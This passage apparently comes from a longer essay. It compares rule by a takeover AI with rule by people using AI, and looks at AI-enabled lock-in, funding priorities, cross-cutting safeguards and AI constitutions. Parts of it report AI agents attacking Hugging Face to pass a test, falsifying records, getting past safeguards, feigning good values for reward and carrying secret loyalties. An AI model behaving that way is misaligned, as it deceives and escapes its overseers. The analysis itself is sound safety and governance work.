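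Voters would also need some warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that people may not detect a gradual loss of control until they have given up their authority, and that researchers still need a formal framework to define it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major decisions at big companies that are made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws.

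Even good statistics might give little warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that can employ people, machines or both. Under some conditions, firms gradually replace their workers as AI improves. Under others, each firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can suddenly put the human firms out of business. The model covers employment, not political power, but in the second case an industry's employment figures could look healthy until shortly before its human firms collapsed. Voters would then have to act while most people still had jobs and the danger was easy to doubt, although that is also when a strike or an election would have the most effect.

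## Would rule by an AI be worse than rule by a few people?

People could lose control gradually without anyone ending up in charge. But a ruler could also emerge, either an AI system or a few people who used AI to seize power. In a 2025 note, Davidson compares how bad these two outcomes would be, leaving aside how likely each is. He leans towards thinking that rule by a few people would be worse, though he has limited confidence in his method.

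### The case against human rulers

Davidson thinks the AI models of early 2025 lived up to human moral standards better than most people do. They seemed patient, honest and kind, and he traces this to their training. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and selfish people still often do well. Developers try to reward models only for good behaviour, and they can monitor what a model does in training and even how it reasons. Parents and teachers also try to reward only good behaviour, but they can't watch a child all day or read his thoughts.

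Davidson also expects people who seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). They might want revenge on their enemies or enjoy hurting them. An AI system with strange aims would probably have no such motive, and its developers would try not to give it one. A human ruler who didn't take an AI system's advice might also make more disastrous mistakes, for example when responding to threats.

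Davidson does think absolute power might improve some of these people, because they often mistreat others to get ahead, and a man who already rules the world has less need to. The record of twentieth-century dictators gives little reason to expect this. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and that only a small part of this brutality was necessary to keep them in power. He says they used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

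### Would a kind AI system stay kind?

Davidson raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that if an AI system seized power, its developers would have failed to train it to accept human control. They might still have partly succeeded in giving it good values, but the takeover would be some evidence that they hadn't.

His second objection is that training is changing. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing software. This rewards a system for making steady progress, finishing before the deadline and ignoring anything the task doesn't require. A ruler with those drives might fill the future with things that nobody values. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face 18 months later, in pursuit of a passing score, fit this worry better than his picture of kind machines.) Systems built for counselling or teaching will probably get more training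 in kindness than systems built for logistics, such as the one that ran the shipping company in version (b). Davidson suggests training AI software engineers in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, and sometimes marking them on how they treat those people.

On the forum LessWrong, people replying to Davidson questioned whether good behaviour shows good values. A system clever enough to understand its training would behave well whatever its values, because good behaviour earns the reward. The manager in the freight example was honest for years for a similar reason. One commenter compared Claude to an alien that has learned that people will kill it if it isn't nice. Another answered that if someone plays a role in every relevant situation, the role is who they are. But no model has yet ruled the world, and a model might behave differently in that situation.

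The commenters also disagreed about how strange an AI system's aims might be. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things people can recognise, because people and machines both tend to form the same broad concepts. A commenter objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. Someone else replied that this is mainly evidence about whether AI systems will adopt the goals people give them, not whether people could recognise their aims. The first commenter agreed, and gave the example of a system that learned to identify measuring rulers in photographs instead of tumours, which researchers could still describe in human terms. But the commenter expected the aims of more complex systems to be harder to understand, and admitted that this was an intuition.

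Davidson's claim that developers can watch AI systems closely faces a similar difficulty. One commenter doubted that people could detect selfishness in a system much cleverer than they are. Davidson asked why they couldn't start with systems of about human ability, which people can check, and use those to help check slightly more capable ones. That might work, but an undetected fault in an early system could affect the checks on all later ones.

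### How seizing power selects for bad values

Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the ones that seize power may have worse values than the people who do. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we could score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we know much less about what they will want. Only people and AI systems that score below −1 would seize power.

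For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cut-off c is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. For people, z is −1 and the average score below the cut-off is −1.5. For AI systems, z is −0.67 and that average is 1 − 3 × 1.27, or −2.8. The AI systems are kinder than people on average, but a tyrant from their group is worse on average because their scores are more spread out, so many of those below the cut-off are far below it.

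Davidson drew a graph to make the same point, then explained why it is misleading. A person or AI with admirable goals could also achieve more of them by ruling the world. Whether it tries depends more on its respect for the law and other people's freedom than on its ultimate goals. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to values, those who seized it would be typical of their groups. The average human ruler would then score 0 and the average AI ruler 1, so AI rule would be better.

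Willingness to seize power is probably only partly related to bad values. Suppose it is, and that, as before, 16 per cent of people and 25 per cent of AI systems would seize power. A correlation of 1 means those with the worst values are always the most willing, and a correlation of 0 means there is no connection.

| Correlation between willingness to seize power and bad values | Average human ruler | Average AI ruler |
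|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

This argument shows that AI rule would be worse only if the correlation between bad values and willingness to seize power is above about 0.44, which is fairly strong. It also assumes that AI systems' values could vary much more than people's. If the standard deviation for AI systems were 1.25 instead of 3, the two rulers would be about equally bad even with a correlation of 1.

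Davidson's conclusion is easiest to defend if the connection is weaker in AI systems than in people. His reason to expect this is that training an AI system to accept human control may be harder than giving it good values, so the first could fail while the second succeeds. People who want absolute power, however, tend to be narcissists. If the correlation were 1 for people and 0 for AI systems, the human ruler would score −1.5 and the AI ruler 1. Davidson's conclusion would also be defensible if far fewer people were willing to seize power. If only people below −2.5 would do it, about one in 160, they would average −2.8, the same as the AI systems in the first calculation.

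How people gain power can also affect how badly they are likely to rule. One reply to Davidson describes a scenario in which an AI company guards its most powerful system poorly and someone steals it. The thief would then rule, and someone able and willing to break into a large corporation would probably be a worse ruler than the company's executives.

Other commenters thought all this matters less than how hard it is to give AI systems good values. Suppose, again for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and the ruler scores 1. If it is hard, the chance is 40 per cent, and the ruler scores −3. Then 95 per cent of AI takeovers happen in the hard case, and the average AI ruler scores −2.8. Someone could therefore be fairly optimistic about AI and still expect an AI ruler to be terrible.

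### What each ruler might do

Several replies to Davidson argued that an AI ruler would be more likely than human rulers to cause human extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI system might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal that doesn't take people into account. A commenter who disagreed pointed out that nobody has ever had enough power to test whether a human ruler would spare everyone else. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed its help. The commenter argued that with machines to do everything, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity.

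The reply was that most of what people want, once they have food and shelter, involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower before him needs other people. The first commenter thought AI companions might satisfy him just as well. That is possible, but a human ruler would have to prefer machines to everyone he knew before he did without people altogether, while an AI ruler would only have to be indifferent to people.

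Lasting tyranny seems more likely under a human ruler, because he is more likely to want subjects. It might not resemble past tyrannies. Caplan suggests that a government could use drugs or genetic engineering to make its population docile, and would then have little need to terrorise them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, similarly argues that if most of the population were AI systems, a dictator could design them to support him and would have no need to watch them. It is hard to say how bad such a world would be for its inhabitants, who might be content but would have had no say in what they wanted.

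The clearest point against human rulers is the risk of deliberate cruelty on a large scale. Making people suffer doesn't help with most goals, so an AI system would seldom have a reason to do it. People have many reasons, including revenge, envy, religious hatred and the wish to deter others. MacAskill thinks the people likely to become dictators are more prone to sadism than the average person, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.

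Either kind of ruler might also use the future for little that anyone would value. One commenter thought a human dictator would care mostly about what happened near him, so any people who settled other galaxies could live much as they liked, even if things were bad around his palace. Another replied that a dictator who wanted to live as long as physically possible would send machines to collect the matter and energy of distant stars for his own use.

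MacAskill points out that an AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, since the AI systems would build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long run is therefore judging that this civilisation would be worse than one run by people. He suspects that most of his readers would agree with that judgment, and doesn't say they would be wrong. But he argues that futures run by different people could also differ enormously in value, so human control wouldn't guarantee a good future.

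### Whether a human ruler would be easier to replace

Several commenters thought people could recover more easily from human rule than from AI rule. A dictator eventually dies, someone may persuade him to change his mind before then, and other people are left to take over from him.

Caplan's account of the main totalitarian regimes partly supports them. Defeat in war ended Nazi rule, but Stalin and Mao governed until they died, even while millions starved. Their successors changed course: Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely gave up Maoist economics. Later, Gorbachev lost control of his reforms and the Soviet state collapsed. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are weakest when they have to find a new leader, because the next one may not believe in the system.

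New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no other countries to be compared with or fall behind. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate would be 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall in that time, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these figures involved a lot of guesswork. When he repeated the 5 per cent figure on Econlib (2008), he warned that a world government set up to prevent other catastrophes might lead to totalitarianism.

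Caplan didn't think better surveillance would have made much difference, because the real danger to these regimes was secret doubters inside the ruling party. AI could deal with that danger by replacing the party. It might also help develop medicine that kept the leader alive, and Caplan thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed healthy.

MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind onto a computer, or training an AI system to imitate him, and then giving every job in the government, police and army to a copy. Such a government might not be stable, since each copy might want to be in charge. A more plausible method, which MacAskill takes from earlier work by Lukas Finnveden and others, is for the ruler to write a constitution and build an AI system whose only aim is to enforce it. The system would control the machines that serve as police and soldiers.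 Its builders would store copies in several places and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions still had the same aim.

A new ruler wouldn't need all of this at once. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then uses those 20 years to gain another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every decade would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance was instead 10 per cent in the first period and halved in each later period, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

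One weak point in this argument is that it usually requires a single power to dominate the world, or at least to be safe from its neighbours. Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the country could use it that way. MacAskill, however, expects AI to improve so fast once it does its own research that even a small lead could become decisive. If Caplan is right, a dictator's rivals will eventually limit him, as they have limited dictators before.

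Davidson told the commenters that a human ruler would ask AI how to make his power permanent. One of them agreed, but still thought a human could die or change his mind more easily than an AI could. A dictator could also give up power, although MacAskill notes that such a ruler would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him. An AI ruler wouldn't age and could copy itself from the start. But it might also have a succession problem. If it wanted to build a more capable system, it would have to make sure that its successor shared its aims, which is the task its developers had failed at with it.

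### How the answer depends on what matters

People who agree about what each ruler would do may still disagree about which ruler is worse. Suppose four outcomes have the following chances, which are invented. Someone with different views about AI would choose different ones.

| Outcome | Chance under a human ruler | Chance under an AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| A decent future | 30% | 20% |
| Lasting tyranny | 55% | 15% |
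| Deliberate cruelty on a large scale | 10% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 64% |

If a decent future is worth 100, extinction 0, tyranny 20 (because life under it is still worth living) and cruelty −100, the human ruler scores 31 on average and the AI ruler 22. If cruelty is worth −1,000 instead, the human ruler scores −59 and the AI ruler 13. So someone who cares above all about preventing terrible suffering should prefer the AI ruler, even though it would probably kill everyone.

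Tyranny might also be worse than extinction if it lasted for ever, as Caplan suggests. If extinction is worth −20 and cruelty −100, the human ruler scores 9 and the AI ruler 16. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's view that a dystopia people can never escape is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is. One commenter on LessWrong thought that almost nothing except endless torture was as bad as extinction, because people who survive a tyranny might still escape it. The chance of escape is a good reason to prefer tyranny to extinction, but a weaker one if the ruler can prevent escape.

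Views about future people also affect the comparison. Huemer (2020) assumes that humanity will last a million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means the loss of 100 million lives on average. Anyone who counts all those lives equally, and thinks most of them would be good, has a strong reason to fear whichever ruler is more likely to cause extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today might well agree, since extinction would kill all of them, while tyranny would spare most.

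The total changes if another civilisation would take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth if people died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he guesses there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. So there might be a 75 per cent chance of some civilisation here without us. If humanity died in an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably replace us. If whatever came after human extinction were worth 20 instead of 0 in the first calculation, the human ruler would score 32 and the AI ruler 35.

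Commenters on LessWrong disagreed. One read Davidson's arguments and concluded that human rule would be better in expectation, but was very uncertain. Another thought the two would have a similar range of results. A third, who had worried about AI for years, was coming round to Davidson's view that human rule might be worse.

Someone who can't decide between these ethical views has some reason to prefer whichever ruler would be easier to remove, because the survivors could then correct a mistake. A human ruler would probably be easier to remove for the first few years, because he could still die, lose his allies or change his mind.

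## What the comparison implies for priorities

A funder who has decided which kind of ruler would be worse still has to decide where to spend the next million dollars, because extra money may do less to reduce the larger danger than the smaller one.

### The larger danger and the next dollar

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover has a 5 per cent chance and counts as a loss of 1, while a takeover by people using AI has a 3 per cent chance and counts as a loss of 0.6. Suppose also that funders spend $100 million a year on preventing the first and $10 million on preventing the second. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 from an AI takeover and 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 from a takeover by people, so the expected loss from an AI takeover is nearly three times as large.

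Extra money usually achieves less as a field grows, because the first funders choose the most promising work. One simple way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk (economists would call these logarithmic returns). Doubling the effort against AI takeover costs another $100 million, while doubling the effort against human takeover costs only $10 million. The good that a small extra sum does is then proportional to the expected loss divided by current spending:

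AI takeover: 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005

Human takeover: 0.018 / 10 = 0.0018

The next dollar therefore does 3.6 times as much good when spent against human takeover as against AI takeover, although AI takeover is the larger danger. This advantage shrinks as funders spend more on preventing human takeover. If spending on AI takeover stayed at $100 million, the advantage would disappear once spending on human takeover reached $36 million. AI takeover would then still be getting nearly three quarters of the total.

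Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Good done by the next dollar against human takeover, relative to AI takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Funders spend only twice as much on AI takeover | 0.7 |
| AI takeover has a 25 per cent chance | 0.7 |
| Human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover | 0.6 |
| Each doubling removes only a quarter as much of the human risk | 0.9 |
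| Extra money never becomes less effective | 0.4 |

The last change matters because the case for favouring a neglected problem depends on diminishing returns. A very new field might not show diminishing returns yet, because a lone researcher with nobody to check her work may achieve little.

Funding work to prevent a small group from seizing power could even do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising how such a group could succeed might give ambitious people ideas or persuade them to act before their rivals do. It therefore advises most people to bear the risk in mind and leave direct work on it to those well placed to do it.

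### How likely is each?

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up", and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. According to the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the coup estimate covers the next 30 years.

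Davidson thought most of the conditions for a coup were fairly likely, but he gave perhaps 40 per cent each to an executive being willing to do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty and to the plan working. Together those two have a 16 per cent chance, and the other conditions lower it further. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a president, and not only a company, could attempt a coup. He considered the risk much greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers start with far more power.

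Davidson also gave a reason for hope. An army would probably use hundreds of different specialised AI systems, and a plotter's AI would have to be able to control enough of them. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign spies. If we replace the invented chances in the worked case with his 10 per cent for each danger and change nothing else, the next dollar does six times as much good against human takeover.

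Surveys cover larger groups of experts, but their questions are slightly different. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's answers from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert sees a 10 per cent chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, the figure is 2 per cent. With rapid progress, the experts also see a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

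These figures do not mean a 10 per cent chance of AI takeover and a 25 per cent chance of human takeover. An AI system could take power and kill few people, while terrorists could use AI to make a virus that killed a tenth of humanity and left nobody in charge. A democracy can also become authoritarian under an elected leader who hardly uses AI.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them gave a probability of 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the question's wording promotes the idea it is meant to test. Across the survey's different wordings, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The answers are also hard to use for this comparison because people could permanently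 lose power to a dictator with AI as well as to AI itself, and some researchers may have been thinking of a dictator.

### Who pays for what

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main AI safety grantmakers. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026, though these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026.

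This figure includes grants for purposes other than preventing AI takeover, such as defending against biological attacks, and leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

Spending to prevent people from using AI to take over is even harder to estimate. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on extreme concentration of power through AI. It also knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, and said that more money was available privately. The $570 million figure for AI takeover is over 140 times as large, but that ratio is unreliable because the $570 million covers too much and the $4 million too little. Some AI safety grants, for example, pay for audits that would also expose an AI's secret loyalty to a person or group. The gap may also have narrowed,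 since Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $31 million through its Freedom Track in 2026, some of which may go towards keeping power dispersed.

A more basic disagreement is over what counts as spending to prevent human takeover. Democracies spend huge sums on courts, parliaments, auditors and police, partly to stop anyone seizing power. If all of that counts, human takeover is one of the least neglected problems in the world. But these institutions work largely because a plotter needs many people's help, and they may not stop one who can use AI instead. It seems reasonable to count them only to the extent that they would stop such a plotter, which nobody has measured. Given the other figures in the worked case, the next dollar does more good against human takeover if work on AI takeover gets more than about 2.8 times as much money. The real ratio could well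 be above that, but the published figures aren't enough to establish it.

### Hanson's advice to wait

Hanson doubts that much money should go to either problem yet. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he expects AI to spread as most technologies have, with many competing suppliers whose products improve gradually, so people can deal with most problems as they appear. He sees no reason to worry more about someone else losing a firm or an army to an AI system than to a group of people. He says that owners have always faced coups and mostly cope, and that liability insurance can compensate bystanders when an AI system crashes someone's car or plane.

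Hanson argues that controlling earlier systems usually required detailed knowledge of how they worked, and that money invested now will pay for more research once people have that knowledge about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* he remarks that the year 1000 would have been far too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $1.63 million in ten years, so spending it today is better only if today's research does more than 1.63 times as much good per dollar as research done ten years from now.

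In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says people should usually wait until a problem shows itself "in a substantial form", unless they have unusual influence early on or face an early choice that will be hard to change.

In 2022, Hanson could fairly write that no recent machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Researchers now have thousands of records of AI systems working together against people's wishes, from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents weren't seeking power, but researchers can use the records to study how such agents recruit each other or get past safeguards. By Hanson's standard, it is no longer too early to work on controlling systems like these. His advice to wait still has some force for research on AI that could run a country, because nobody has seen such a system and today's designs may be a poor guide to it.

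His claim that other people's losses of control hardly concern us is less convincing. OpenAI lost control of its agents, and another company suffered the attack. The people of Manchuria had good reason to care whether Tokyo controlled the Kwantung Army. Insurance might pay for the damage to a company's computers, but it could not compensate a population for losing its government.

Waiting also looks riskier for human takeover, because early choices may matter a great deal. Forethought points out that powerful people have good reason to accept limits on everyone while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Suppose three chief executives each think they have a one in three chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. By that estimate, each is twice as likely to be ruled by one of the others as to rule, so each might support strict outside audits. Once one of them is clearly ahead, he has much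 less reason to agree and more power to refuse. A rule about who can command AI may also stay useful longer than technical research, which may go out of date as AI changes.

### Does worrying about AI distract from other harms?

Some critics think warnings about AI destroying humanity distract from the harm that companies and governments are already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from articles and interviews. The critics say the warnings attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy and companies steer public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru distrusts the warnings partly because some of the people giving them also invest heavily in AI.

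Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, also dominated policy while playing down the dangers of their products. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

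The Newsom example is weaker now, because he signed a different law on catastrophic risks in 2025. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots that year, so neither law crowded out the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a summary in which Hoes says that the 10,800 participants consistently gave priority to threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about parliaments and foundations, which have limited time and money and must turn some things down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a company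 that removes biased material from its training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The experiment also doesn't settle the version of the argument that matters more here, which is that talk of AI escaping human control may draw attention away from the humans who control it. A company could spend years testing whether its model would rebel and learn nothing about what its chief executive might order the model to do. A seizure of power by an executive is quite different from bias or job losses, so people could stay alert to those harms and still overlook that risk.

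Worry about AI takeover can also make a coup harder. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a company plotting a coup would need to get its AI into the army quickly, and that a company afraid of misaligned AI would hesitate to do that. Davidson agreed that this offered some hope, though he expects that many companies won't be worried enough.

### Protection against both dangers

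Some safeguards work whether the threat comes from a person or from the AI. An auditor who can examine a model, its training data and the code that trained it may find a hidden aim without knowing in advance whether an executive put it there or it arose by accident. In the shipping company example, such an audit might have exposed the finance director in version (c) and shown that the system's only aim was tonnage in version (b). The auditor must be independent of the company's leaders, since they may have something to hide. For the same reason, Forethought wants AI companies to have security that even senior executives can't bypass.

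Separating duties also protects against both dangers. Davidson told AXRP that the people who give a model its personality and goals would be well placed to add a secret loyalty. If they could also read the code their colleagues use to test the model, they could train it to pass. Keeping the tests from them prevents this. The same rule should apply to AI systems as they take over the work, because a system that both trains and tests its successor could pass on its own aims.

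Complete records of who changed a model, and when, would help investigators whether the plotters were people or AI systems. The records would need to be out of reach of both the executives and the AI systems whose work they describe. Storing a copy with an outside body would make it harder for agents to falsify the records, as some did at OpenAI. That body would also need enough staff to read them in time.

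An army that buys AI from several suppliers is harder for a plotter to control, and a fault in one supplier's model is less likely to disable everything at once. But competition gives suppliers a reason to skimp on safety, which makes misaligned AI more likely. For buying from several suppliers to protect against both plotters and misaligned AI, governments would probably have to set safety standards that every supplier must meet.

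### Where one protection weakens another

A single national AI project could spend more time on safety because it would have no domestic rivals, but whoever ran it would control the most powerful AI in the country. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could still make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little restrains AI companies or a president who demands AI without safeguards. He prefers several projects under strict regulation.

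Government oversight of AI companies involves a similar tradeoff. Oversight makes it harder for a company executive to seize power, but it may make it easier for government officials to do so. Giving the legislature and the courts some of the oversight would reduce that danger, though it would also slow decisions.

Restricting access to a dangerous model protects the public from criminals and terrorists who might misuse it, but it can also leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has. In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such an order may keep the models from enemies, but it doesn't stop the people who still have access from misusing them. To address this risk, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous models with several trusted groups, including some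 outside the company and the government.

An off switch can be used to stop a takeover or to help carry one out. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the view that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system. They quote Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried about AI. That would work only if whoever holds the switch wants to stop the takeover. A president who held the only switch to his army's robots could turn off the ones that refused to help him seize power.

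### Should an AI system always obey?

An AI system that always obeyed its principal would never rebel, but it would help carry out a coup if its principal ordered one. A system that refused illegitimate orders could stop the coup, but it would have to decide which orders were illegitimate, and it might decide badly or use that judgement as a pretext for pursuing its own aims.

As a rough illustration using the figures from the worked case, suppose that training AI systems to refuse cuts the chance of a human takeover from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The training is worthwhile unless it also raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than 1.2 percentage points, from 5 per cent to above 6.2 per cent.

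How much it would raise that chance depends on what the system does after it refuses. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can put down his rifle or turn it on his commander. A system trained only to stop work gains no power by refusing, but one trained to prevent coups by any means might deceive its operators or lock them out, and those are the abilities that make a misaligned system dangerous. So developers can avoid much of the conflict by training systems to refuse without resisting. But an army whose robots all stopped work at once could still be in serious trouble, especially if the robots had misunderstood a lawful order in wartime.

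Anthropic takes roughly this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Like Forethought, Anthropic hopes that an AI's refusal could take the place of refusal by soldiers or officials. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

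The constitution also limits how Claude may disagree. Claude may object and decline to help, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being retrained or shut down. If someone steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official procedures, Claude should stop helping and become passive. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

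The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own fundamental rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products with its models, then those of users. The model must not pursue further goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or enforcing law or morality. OpenAI also says it won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

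Anthropic and OpenAI both reject complete obedience, and neither wants its models to fight back. They differ more on how a model should recognise a coup. Anthropic describes illegitimate power in general terms and relies on Claude to recognise it, which might help with a plot that nobody foresaw. OpenAI relies more on prohibitions and a clear order of authority. That may make its models more predictable, but a plotter could look for steps that no rule covers.

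Both approaches have the same weak point. A model that accepts retraining can refuse an order only until someone retrains it to obey, and a company's leaders can also rewrite the document. A chief executive planning a coup would presumably try both. A model that could resist his retraining could also resist engineers who were correcting a real fault. The protection therefore has to come from people, for example through a rule that no executive can change a model's training alone, and auditors who check that nobody has. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The models that an army or a company's own researchers use may matter most in a coup.

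### Which danger do current rules cover?

Rules for advanced AI deal more directly with AI escaping control than with people using it to take power. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers names four risks that companies must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Someone plotting to take power might need some of these abilities, so the safeguards could hinder the plot. But neither document treats a seizure of power by the company's own leaders as a separate risk.

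California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks follows a similar pattern. It covers incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The incident must also contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A bloodless coup in which the model obeyed its developer throughout would probably not be covered. Other parts of the law might still help, because they protect employees who report serious dangers and require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

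The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This helps to prevent a weapon from acting on its own, but does little to stop a commander who intends to misuse it. Forethought proposes adding a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In the earlier example of ten battalions near the capital, if each person could direct only one or two robot battalions, a president would have to persuade several other commanders to join a coup, as past plotters have had to do.

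The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But unless the restriction also covers use inside the company that developed the system, its executives could go on using a model that nobody outside the company can use.
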